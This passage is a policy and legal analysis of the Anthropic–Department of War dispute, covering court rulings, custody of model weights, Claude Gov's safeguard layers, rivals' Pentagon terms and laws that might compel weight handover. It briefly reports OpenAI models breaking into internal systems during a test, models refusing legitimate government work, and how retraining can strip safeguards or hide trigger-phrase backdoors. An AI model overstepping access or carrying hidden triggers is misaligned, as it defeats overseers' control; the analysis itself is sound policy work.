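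Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the oral argument she had called the department's action "a spectacular overreach", Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. In her opinion, "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", so the 2018 law covers only "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had written its restrictions openly into its contracts. She therefore thought it fell outside the definition, and didn't need to reach the free speech claim. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary, gets this backwards.)

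The majority relied on dictionaries instead. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, reports in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Under those definitions, a program that stops working when too many people log in might count as a supply-chain risk. An agency must also find that excluding the product is necessary and that no milder measure would be enough, but the majority let Hegseth make "a clean break" without studying each use of Claude.

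Congress wrote "any person" when it could have copied "adversary" from the 2010 law, which supports the majority's reading. But Henderson's reading fits the list of verbs better, and Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the legislative history also points to different threats from the one the court found.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when there is no sign of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Morse counted three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed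 rulings that favoured the executive. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

### What refusal cost

The contract itself, worth at most $100 million a year, was a small part of Anthropic's business. The threat to its other sales was far larger. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the threatened loss was

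$2 billion ÷ $0.1 billion = 20

times the yearly value of the contract. The estimate comes from the company's own evidence in a lawsuit, where it had reason to choose a high figure, and the March injunction came before anyone could test it. Still, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

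Government lawyers later described the designation under the 2010 law much more narrowly than Hegseth had. They told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the department, and even as a general tool for writing software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But cautious customers may go further than the law requires. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

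A developer that earns almost nothing from the military can still be vulnerable to it, because the Pentagon buys from many companies, and most of them will drop a software supplier if they have to choose between the two. Anthropic withstood this pressure partly because nearly all of its revenue came from elsewhere and because a court stepped in within a month. A start-up that earned half its income from defence contracts would probably have signed by the deadline.

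Rivals seem to have been more willing to accept the department's terms. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power". OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Hegseth had ordered the "any lawful use" language into every AI contract before the eight companies agreed in May to put their products on classified networks, so they presumably accepted some form of it.

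It is less clear how much each of them gave up. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's deal. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

A developer can't prevent a use it objects to by withholding its model if another company will supply the same capability. A limit would hold only if several leading developers adopted it, or if one of them had a model that the government couldn't match elsewhere. Anthropic's Mythos may be such a model, since the NSA and NASA reportedly began using it in April, weeks after the president said the government didn't need the company's technology.

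Henderson wrote that a replacement for Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". If the September ruling stands, a developer that wants to keep limits on military use would be safer never selling to the military. The department would then have fewer suppliers, which would add to the dependence that the memorandum is meant to end.

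### Elected governments and vendors

Many people who don't want to punish Anthropic still think it shouldn't decide how the armed forces use AI. Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to pay for a programme, but the public has no vote on who runs a software company. A company might also set limits that people who like Anthropic's two limits would oppose. For example, a supplier with foreign investors to please could forbid the use of its model to defend Taiwan, as openly as Anthropic set its own limits.

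Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, makes a moderate version of this case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agrees that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

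One disputed detail gives this argument some force. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in a meeting on December 4, 2025, that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic was apparently trying to be flexible, but granting exceptions by telephone makes a company executive part of a military decision. A commander can at least plan around a fixed prohibition, for instance by using another model.

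In his public refusal, Amodei accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He claimed that a seller may decline to supply a product for certain purposes, as sellers in most markets can. His main reason for refusing on autonomous weapons was reliability. The department could test Claude itself and decide to run the risk, but it would be odd to treat a manufacturer's warning about its own product as sabotage.

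Surveillance is a harder case, because Amodei's objection was that the law hasn't caught up with the technology. Fixing that is the job of an elected legislature, and a company that fills the gap itself is making public policy. Until Congress acts, though, "lawful" means in practice whatever the executive's own lawyers approve. The memorandum forbids unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, but it states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. Similarly, Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons comes from a departmental directive, which the memorandum required Hegseth to update within 90 days. The democratic argument is strongest where Congress has made a clear decision, but on these two uses Congress had left most of the choice to the department that wanted the contract.

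### Would custody end the dependence?

Custody of the weights would solve part of the problem, though the department had already solved that part to some extent. The Claude models on its systems were static copies that Anthropic couldn't withdraw or alter, so they arguably met most of section 2(c) before Trump signed it. Anthropic's only remaining power over those copies was to invoke the contract and, if necessary, sue. A government that held the weights outright, with a permanent right to use them, would also be free of that legal constraint.

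A drive holding a model's weights is worth much less to the state without the right to keep using them. In August 2025, the Pentagon published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI systems. The Anthropic dispute broke out within five months, and Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that it exposed a conflicted strategy. A licence to keep using each delivered version after a contract ended would protect the department against a sudden break with the developer, whether or not it held the weights itself.

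Neither custody nor a licence provides the next model. Suppose, for illustration, that free downloadable models trail the best commercial ones by nine months. If a developer stopped supplying the government, the government's copy would be no better than a free model after nine months. Hegseth allowed six months for replacing Claude, which leaves

9 − 6 = 3 months

to spare. So a copy would last long enough to cover a change of supplier, though not by much. The margin depends on the task as well. An old model can go on translating documents for years, but one that defends networks has to keep up with the models attacking them.

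Retraining the copy would only adapt an old model. To be fully independent, the state would have to train frontier models itself, which would require researchers who now mostly work for the developers. The memorandum lets agencies develop AI internally where commercial products are unsuitable and calls for a plan to build secure computing facilities, but it is mostly based on the assumption that agencies will keep buying commercial products.

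New versions also bring back the problem of trust. A developer that wanted to sabotage the military could hide the change in the next model, and the government would have to install it or fall behind, whether or not it held the old weights. Testing is the main defence, and the memorandum orders standard methods for it. Testers can fairly easily catch a model that refuses ordinary military tasks, but they are much less likely to find a hidden trigger phrase.

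Having several suppliers does more about long-term dependence than having a copy. Take two developers, each with an independent 5 percent chance of cutting off the government in a given year. The chance of losing both is

0.05² = 0.25%

The memorandum directs agencies to update their buying rules so they can bring in the best models from multiple vendors. The real figure would be higher than 0.25 percent, since developers share cloud firms and may object to the same uses. The second model also helps only if people have tested it, connected it to their other software and learned to use it before they need it. This preparation is expensive, and an agency under pressure to save money will be tempted to skip it.

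A contract could cover the remaining gap by requiring a developer to give six months' notice before it stops supplying a model and to help the state switch to another. Amodei offered roughly that before the talks broke down.

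## What can a government do with its copy that the developer cannot prevent?

Once a model runs on someone else's machines, its developer can prevent very little of what people do with it. Whatever the developer trained into the weights stays in the copy, at least until someone retrains the model. Filters and monitoring work only if somebody runs them, and that may no longer be the developer. The developer also can't check whether users follow its usage policy. The companies that supply the Pentagon have chosen to give up different amounts of this control.

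### Three layers of safeguards

The military version of Claude is the best-documented example, because Anthropic had to explain in court how it works and the government didn't dispute the explanation. From March 2025, the Department of War used Claude Gov, a line of models for national security customers, through partner companies' platforms. According to the August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic only supplied the model to the department or to one of its main contractors.

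The first layer of safeguards is training. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse specific tasks, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons. It also trains the model on a written "constitution" of general principles, including respect for privacy and political freedom, according to the D.C. Circuit's September opinion. Claude Gov is trained somewhat differently from the public model. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the same case, explains that ordinary versions may refuse to work with classified material and that Claude Gov handles it better.

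All of this training survives the handover because it is in the weights, but it does not always work as intended. The model may refuse a legitimate request, or accept a forbidden one that someone has reworded. If a customer on Anthropic's own servers kept rewording a refused request, the company could notice and close the account, but it would not know if this happened on a military network. General principles also make it hard for the buyer to predict what the model will refuse. A government lawyer told the appeals court that Claude might contain restrictions "that the government isn't aware of", Bloomberg Government reported.

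The second layer, filters and monitoring, mostly disappears. On the public version of Claude, software watches for harmful activity as it happens and sometimes steps in. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives prompts a risk score and records it. The monitor can't block a request or change the model's behaviour. Anthropic can't see the scores, though presumably someone in the government or at a partner company can.

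The third layer is the usage policy, which prohibits mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin's order treats this policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the department used the model. If an analyst had asked Claude Gov to search through thousands of Americans' messages, the model might have refused because of its training. If it had complied, the monitor might have recorded a high score, but Anthropic would not have found out.

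| Safeguard | On the developer's own servers | Claude Gov on partner platforms | Weights the government can open and retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Works, and the developer can replace the model at any time | Works as it did in the version the government approved | Lasts only as long as the government wants it to |
| Filters and monitoring | Developer can detect and block misuse | Records risk scores the developer can't see, and blocks nothing | Whatever the government decides to run |
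| Usage policy | Developer can close the account | Developer can sue, if it finds out about a breach | The same, if the contract includes a policy |

### A sealed copy and an open one

The last two columns of the table differ in who can open the files. When a cloud firm runs the model under contract, the firm's administrators handle the weights, while officials send prompts and receive answers. Without the developer's knowledge, the officials can still give the model standing instructions, connect it to secret databases and use its answers as they like. They could even train a smaller model on those answers. Anthropic caught three Chinese companies collecting Claude's answers on a large scale, but only because the conversations took place on a service it could monitor.

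To change Claude itself, officials would need the cloud firm's help. The firm's contract with the developer probably forbids giving it, and a firm that sells access to many companies' models has good reason to keep their trust. It may also have a financial stake in the developer. Anthropic disclosed in its brief that Amazon's cloud business and Google each own at least 10 percent of the company. But the Pentagon is also an important customer of these cloud firms.

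A government that has the weights in readable form can remove the trained safeguards by further training, without anyone's help. It can also keep the original and use whichever version suits the task.

There is no public evidence that the US military has done this to Claude. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a live account of the July hearing, reports that a government lawyer told Lin the department had never asked Anthropic for a special model and simply wanted to use the product without the company's limits. But the department does want more freedom to make changes. According to Business Law Today, its 2025 guide to intellectual property in military AI was meant to secure the rights to modify such systems "with or without" the contractors' participation. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported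 early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models. The developers, a contractor or the department itself could have done the tuning.

### What the developer loses

The developer most obviously loses the ability to detect misuse, and it may lose the government's trust by asking how its model is used. An Anthropic executive reportedly asked Palantir about Claude's role in the Venezuela operation. Anthropic had little other way to find out, and the question became one of the government's reasons for distrusting the company. In Parloff's account, a government lawyer argued that company executives have no business questioning how and why the military uses a technology.

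Faults are also harder to correct, because Anthropic can only fix Claude Gov by replacing it with a new version. The department and its cloud providers test that version with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests and only responds to the department's feedback. If Anthropic discovered that a model already in use tended to misread map coordinates, it could warn the department, but the faulty version would keep running until officials approved a new one or switched it off.

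A developer also can't be sure of getting a model back. The government told Lin that the department would finish removing Anthropic's products by September 30. Anthropic has no access to the machines, so it has to take the word of the department and its contractors that nobody kept a copy.

If agencies retrain their copies, the developer won't know how many versions of its model exist. Suppose a developer delivers a new model every three months, and five agencies each adapt it for two different tasks. In a year that makes

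4 × 5 × 2 = 40

derivatives, and the developer may know only about the four models it delivered. If it then finds a serious flaw in one of the four, it can't tell which of the ten derivatives of that model still have the flaw.

This makes it hard for a developer to vouch for a model that carries its name. The safety tests that developers publish apply only to the version they tested. If a retrained Claude helped to select the wrong building for an air strike, newspapers would report that Claude had chosen it. Anthropic couldn't establish whether the cause was its own training, the agency's training, or an officer's careless instruction, and the agency might prefer not to settle the question.

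### What the government gains

The government wants much of the independence from the developer that its own copy provides. The prompts that military planners write before a raid might reveal the target, the date and the gaps in their intelligence. The planners have good reason to keep these prompts off a private company's systems, which a foreign spy service may have entered. The government has also seen developers' systems fail, as in 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into some of the company's internal systems during a test that went wrong. A separate copy would have kept running, and its users' prompts would have been on other systems.

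A government copy also protects users from changes they didn't ask for. A developer that tightens a filter on its public service may suddenly block an intelligence agency's legitimate work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a similar problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. The Pentagon warned in its risk memo that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced", but a model on the department's systems doesn't change between versions. Planners can therefore learn its weaknesses and expect them to stay the same until the next version.

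A sealed copy provides nearly all of these benefits. The government can hide its prompts or avoid a bad update without the right to retrain the model. It can also maintain secrecy without excluding the developer completely. Anthropic had a top secret facility clearance and cleared personnel who could have examined some failures that the department couldn't show to the rest of the company.

An agency could also retrain the model to teach it the vocabulary of secret files, or to remove a refusal that interferes with the agency's work, without explaining to a supplier why it wants the change. That may be very valuable for some intelligence work. Retraining also lets the agency remove the only one of the three layers that can still stop a user on a government network.

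### OpenAI kept the filters

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department of War on February 27, 2026, the day the government broke with Anthropic. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", essentially the wording Anthropic had refused. But OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reports that the company kept "full discretion" over its "safety stack", the filters and other protections around the model, and that it can run and update the filters itself. OpenAI doesn't supply versions without safeguards or install models on "edge devices", which are computers in the field, such as one inside a drone. Cleared OpenAI engineers help the department, and cleared safety researchers also take part.

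OpenAI describes the arrangement as "cloud-only" but doesn't name the cloud. Because the agreement covers classified work, the model probably runs in a cloud firm's secure data centre rather than on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's control would then depend on its cleared staff being able to reach the filters and on the cloud firm not letting anyone run the model without them. If both conditions hold, OpenAI has kept a layer of protection that Anthropic gave up with Claude Gov.

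OpenAI made this comparison itself, criticising other developers for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. The criticism fits Claude Gov fairly well, since Anthropic had firm prohibitions but almost no way to enforce them. OpenAI accepted looser wording and kept some means of enforcement, which Amodei dismissed as theatre. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the filters are meant to detect and how often they block a request.

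OpenAI hasn't insisted on these terms everywhere. Its o3 model runs at Los Alamos, a Department of Energy laboratory, on a machine with no outside connection. OpenAI can't operate filters there remotely, so any filtering depends on the people who run the machine.

The military is also pressing for fewer refusals. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", citing records that The Intercept had sued to obtain. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's account, because a model that rarely refuses can still have filters around it, but blocking requests would then depend more on those filters.

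OpenAI's arrangement also seems to conflict with section 2(c) of the White House memorandum of June 2026, under which suppliers must not be able to block or degrade a system that troops depend on. OpenAI can update its filter at its own discretion, which gives it some of that ability. Unless the department accepts this as an exception, OpenAI will have to give up some of the discretion it described in February.

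Google seems to have given up more in its agreement of April 2026. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* adds that Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Both accounts rely on reporting by The Information, a technology news site. But Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist who spent two months trying to prevent the deal, described the terms similarly and called them "shameful". Under terms like these, the developer may still operate the filters, but the customer has a large say in what they block.

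### Which promises can anyone check?

A developer can check a promise about where its model runs much more easily than one about what people use it for. The table applies this to OpenAI's published terms. The last column is a judgement rather than a finding.

| Promise | What OpenAI could examine | How well that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The model runs only in the cloud | Where its staff have installed it | Well, unless the host can copy the files |
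| OpenAI runs the filters | Its own software and records | Well |
| The NSA and similar agencies need a separate agreement | Which offices have accounts | Fairly well, though users can pass answers on |
| No deliberate surveillance of Americans | Prompts and answers | Poorly |
| No directing of autonomous weapons where the rules require human control | Prompts, and the software connected to the model | Poorly |

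Surveillance is hard to detect because a prompt rarely reveals its purpose. If an agency asks the model to match two lists of names and phone numbers, a filter can't determine whether the people are Americans, where the lists came from, or what will happen to those who appear on both. An agency can also split a large operation into hundreds of requests that each look routine. The clause forbids only "deliberate" tracking and "intentional" surveillance, so even a complete record of the prompts might not prove a breach.

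OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons are impossible under its agreement because they would need a model on the weapon itself. A drone does need an onboard model if it has lost its radio link, but with a working link it could receive its target from a distant data centre. OpenAI might then see only a request to identify the objects in a photograph.

The weapons clause may also cause trouble. It bars the model from directing weapons independently wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI believes that the contract fixes today's standards even if the rules later change. The language it has published cites one directive on autonomous weapons, dated January 25, 2023, but gives no date for "Department policy" in general. In June, the White House ordered the department to update that directive. If the new version requires less human control, OpenAI and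 the department could read the clause differently.

A developer that discovers a breach has few good options. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract, but it has seen what happened to Anthropic after a disagreement over terms. A cleared engineer who noticed the breach might not be allowed to describe it to executives who lack clearances.

Someone inside the government could check instead. Claude Gov's monitor already produced a record of risky prompts, and the department's inspector general or the staff of a congressional committee could review such records without showing them to the developer. This would protect the public better than a promise nobody can verify, provided the reviewers didn't answer to the commanders whose prompts they were reading.

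### Retraining out of sight

Private retraining also threatens the integrity of the model. Government lawyers made part of this argument against Anthropic when, in Parloff's account, they told Lin that the department can take a rifle apart to check it against the specification but can't do that with a frontier model, so each new version might contain an undisclosed restriction. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the appeals court accepted the department's fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design". But a model is just as opaque after an agency has retrained it. A disloyal employee or a foreign spy with access to the training examples could plant a hidden fault that the agency's own engineers would have trouble finding.

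Mistakes are more likely than sabotage. Training that changes one behaviour can unintentionally change others. An agency that trained a model to stop refusing questions about explosives might also make it less willing to admit uncertainty, and the engineers would notice only if they tested for that.

They might well miss a rare fault. Suppose a fault appears in one prompt out of 100,000, and the agency tests its retrained model with 10,000 prompts. Its chance of seeing the fault even once is

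1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

If a public service answering 100 million prompts a day had the same fault, it would appear about 1,000 times a day, and some users would complain. This comparison slightly overstates the public service's advantage, because ordinary customers don't ask about missile sites and would never trigger a fault that affects only those questions. Still, a developer learns a lot from its millions of users, and much of that knowledge stops applying once an agency changes the model.

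Retraining also weakens the best check against tampering. An agency can compare the digital fingerprint of an unaltered copy with the one the developer issued. After retraining, the fingerprints no longer match, and the agency can't tell from this whether its own engineers made all the changes. It can take a new fingerprint when training ends, but that only helps detect later changes. A similar weakness helped the hackers who broke into Juniper. The company's encryption already used an unexplained value of its own, which the hackers replaced with theirs.

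Some retraining methods avoid part of this problem by leaving the original weights unchanged and storing the changes in a separate, smaller file. The agency can then verify the original against the developer's fingerprint, and remove the changes if the model starts to misbehave. Someone still has to examine the smaller file, and the developer's employees are the best qualified to do so. An agency could let a few of them with security clearances test each retrained model before anyone relied on it. The agency would give up some secrecy, and the developer might learn about uses it dislikes.

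## Which US laws could force a developer to hand over weights?

No US law clearly entitles the government to demand a developer's weights, and developers agreed to every publicly known transfer. The closest is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 so that the president could direct private industry for national defence. It gives the government a strong claim to information about a model and to faster service, but only a doubtful claim to the weights. The Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic in February 2026 but never did, so no court has decided whether it covers weights.

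### Six demands

A law that supports a mild demand may not support a more drastic one. The table lists demands a government might make of a developer, roughly from mildest to most drastic. The last column is our judgement, because courts have ruled on very little of this.

| Demand | Best legal basis today | Strength of the government's case |
|---|---|---|
| Information about a model | DPA, Title VII | Strong |
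| Priority service | DPA, Title I | Strong |
| Service without usage limits | DPA, Title I | Could go either way |
| A retrained model | DPA, Title I | Weak |
| A copy of the weights | DPA, Title I | Weak, but better against a developer that has supplied weights before |
| Ownership of the company | None that compels a sale | Very weak without a new law |

A judge might see handing over a copy of the weights as a smaller burden than retraining the model, because copying takes a few hours and retraining takes engineers' time. But the developer loses far more by handing over the weights.

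### What survives of the 1950 Act

The original Act had seven titles. Title II let the president requisition property, or take it and pay for it, and would have been the obvious title to use for weights. Congress let it expire in 1953, along with the powers over prices, wages, labour disputes and consumer credit, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Titles I, III and VII remain.

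Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president put defence contracts ahead of a company's other work. An agency does this by giving its order a rating. An order rated DO goes ahead of unrated orders, and one rated DX goes ahead of both. The Interior Department's new rule for energy orders gives a company 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order (Headwaters Wire, *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures*, 2026). The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year, mostly for routine supplies. A developer with a rated order would have to answer the government's prompts first when its servers were busy.

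Title I also lets the president require a company to accept a contract. A broader power lets him allocate materials, services and facilities, deciding who gets them and on what terms, if he thinks national defence calls for it. The government used this allocation power during the Korean War to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories, and has used it very little since.

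The president must find that a material is scarce and essential to defence before controlling its general distribution in the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes this finding as a condition on all of Title I, but the statute requires it only for control of the civilian market. Taking one copy of a model wouldn't stop the developer from selling access to everyone else, so the president probably wouldn't need to make the finding to obtain the weights.

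Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the president collect information from companies. President Biden used it in section 4.2 of his October 2023 executive order on AI to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training runs and safety tests. They also had to report who possessed the weights and how the weights were protected. The order didn't require developers to hand over the weights. Republicans called even these reporting rules overreach, and the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, criticised Biden for basing them on a Cold War law. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

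Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets officials subpoena information and inspect a company's records and property to help them administer the Act, for instance by finding out what industry can produce. An agency might try to subpoena weights under this power, since they are information in the everyday sense. The Act's purpose would cover inspecting how a developer stores its weights, but not running the model for intelligence work. Officials must also keep most of what they collect confidential.

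Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order under the Act faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the prison term would worry its executives. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, and a company would risk much larger fines for contempt by defying the court.

Nobody can win damages from a company for complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists this protection among the few provisions of the act that never expire.

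### An Act with an expiry date

Most of the Act was due to expire on September 30, 2026, but Congress extended it to December 11 in a stopgap spending law (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed the law on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The powers are therefore still in force in early December.

A House committee voted 41–0 in April for H.R. 7688, which would extend the expiring provisions of the Defense Production Act to September 2031. The Congressional Research Service reported that nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August. Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times, usually before it expired, but let it lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025.

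If the Act lapsed again, agencies couldn't issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones. They could arguably still place new orders under open-ended contracts that already had a rating, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, an alert from the law firm Haynes Boone. A lapse might therefore give less relief to a developer with such a contract than to one without.

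### The threat against Anthropic

Reports differed on what Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wanted the Act to achieve when he threatened Amodei with it on February 24, 2026. A senior defence official told Axios that the aim was to make Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards (*Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*). The Associated Press explainer *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, by Grantham-Philips, described a broader right to use Anthropic's products whether or not the company approved. The Washington Post, quoted in The UnPopulist's *The Department of Defense Threatens to Appropriate an AI Company*, wrote of forcing the company "to share its novel technology". That technology could include the weights, but none of these reports mentions them.

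The next day, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, published *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. He thought the Pentagon most likely wanted Claude without the limits in Anthropic's contract. He argued that the government's power to demand this under the Act depended on whether Claude without those limits counted as the same product as Claude with them.

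The government could argue that Anthropic already sells the product it wants, since the weights and capabilities would be identical and only the terms of sale would change. It could also rely on the president's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he chose. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of the product and that it offered nobody an unrestricted Claude. A Commerce Department rule would help the company, because it lets a supplier reject a rated order from a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Rozenshtein expected neither side to win easily but thought the breadth of the allocation power slightly favoured the government.

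Forced retraining would be harder to justify, because a Claude with different behaviour looks much more like a new product. The government's one argument from the text would be that retraining counts as the development of critical technology, which the Act includes in its definition of "services".

James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, doubts that the Act lets the government make companies accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily make. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, believe it does. Baker, whom Rozenshtein quotes, thinks that if Congress had meant to grant this power, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law".

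The major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize any vast executive power, supports Baker. The Supreme Court had just used it to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs. But Congress plainly wrote the Defense Production Act (DPA) to let presidents direct parts of the economy, so a court couldn't use the doctrine to reject every order under it. The government's position is weaker the less its demand resembles faster delivery of something the company already sells.

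### From the service to the weights

Neither Rozenshtein nor Baker directly considers a demand for weights, and the distinction between old and new products is hard to apply to one. The weights already exist, so in that respect handing them over would require less of a developer than retraining would. But a developer usually sells a model's answers and keeps the model. The government would argue that it was demanding the same product in another form, while the developer would argue that the weights are what it uses to make the product.

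The Act's definition of "materials" helps the government somewhat, because it includes technical information ancillary to the use of a product. During the pandemic, some legal scholars argued that this let the president make vaccine companies share their manufacturing methods with other firms. Neither the Trump nor the Biden administration tried this. Weights also fit the definition poorly, since they are most of the product rather than something that helps a customer use it.

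Baker's objection seems even stronger here. If Congress must speak clearly before a company has to make an unfamiliar product, it should have to speak at least as clearly before a company has to give up its most valuable secret. The Act also originally had a separate title for taking property, which suggests that Congress never meant Title I to authorize it.

A developer could also cite the Commerce rule, which lets a company refuse an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". The rule also lets a company refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. That should protect a model a developer uses internally and has never released.

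The rule gives less protection to a developer that has already delivered weights to someone. OpenAI supplied o3 to Los Alamos in May 2025, and Anthropic gave cloud firms the Claude models that ran on the Pentagon's networks. Officials could argue that both companies now supply weights. The companies would answer that they had licensed certain models to certain hosts on negotiated terms. A developer whose weights had never left its own servers would have a simpler case, so voluntary cooperation may make later compulsion a little easier.

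These exceptions apply unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, so they would protect a developer more from a purchasing officer who overreaches than from a president determined to get the weights.

The government could also send its order to the cloud firm that stores the weights. The firm could object that it rents out computers and doesn't sell its customers' models. But it would have less reason to fight than the developer, and if it complied, the Act would protect it from a claim for damages. Once the hardware is reliable enough, confidential computing could protect a developer from losing its weights this way.

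### Other laws that come close

Several other laws give the government power over sensitive technology or the companies that hold it. Most stop people from sharing something, and the rest help investigators collect evidence or intelligence.

| Law | What it lets the government do | Does it reach the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Forbid or license transfers of technology abroad | It can restrict them but not collect them |
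| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Block dealings that involve foreign interests, after the president declares an emergency | It can block transfers but not take an American developer's property |
| Invention Secrecy Act (1951) | Order secrecy for an invention in a patent application | No, unless the developer puts them in an application |
| Atomic Energy Act (1954) | Restrict data on nuclear weapons | It might restrict a model that contained such data |
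| All Writs Act (1789) | Let courts order people to help carry out other court orders | Perhaps as evidence in a particular case |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (1978) | Make communications firms assist surveillance | No, though it can reach some users' messages |

Export controls have come closest to explicitly regulating weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export, which matters to developers with many foreign researchers. In June 2026 an export directive led Anthropic to switch off two models temporarily, but the government did not receive a copy of either model that it could run.

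The emergency powers law lets the president confiscate property only when the United States is fighting a war or has been attacked, and only from foreigners who took part in the hostilities. That could cover a hostile state's data centre on American soil, but not an American company's model.

The Invention Secrecy Act depends on someone applying for a patent, and developers keep their weights as trade secrets because a patent requires publication. In 1979 the government used the "born secret" rule of the Atomic Energy Act to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case months later when similar material appeared elsewhere. Officials might try the same argument against a model that could explain how to build a nuclear bomb. They could then limit who had access to the weights, but the Atomic Energy Act doesn't make the model government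 property.

The government tested the All Writs Act against Apple in 2016. The FBI had a locked iPhone used by one of the two attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would let agents guess the passcode without the phone erasing itself. Apple refused, and the FBI withdrew its request in March after paying someone else to unlock the phone.

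In a New York drug case, another magistrate judge rejected a similar demand, finding that the government wanted a power "that Congress chose not to confer". Rozenshtein points out that the government would have a stronger case under the DPA, because the All Writs Act only fills gaps in other laws, while the DPA expressly authorises compulsion. But both cases suggest that judges dislike making a company build something to defeat its own product's protections.

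A demand for existing weights would avoid that objection, since nobody would have to write anything new. But a writ has to help a court with a case. If thieves used a stolen model to rob a bank, investigators might get a warrant for a copy to examine as evidence, but the warrant wouldn't let the NSA run the model for years.

Intelligence law mostly covers communications. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government direct a provider to help it collect the messages of foreigners abroad, which might include their conversations with a chatbot. Section 215 of the Patriot Act was broader. Until it lapsed in 2020, it let the FBI ask a secret court for "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation. But it was for gathering evidence, and using it to equip an agency with a model would have stretched that purpose.

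### Seizure without Congress

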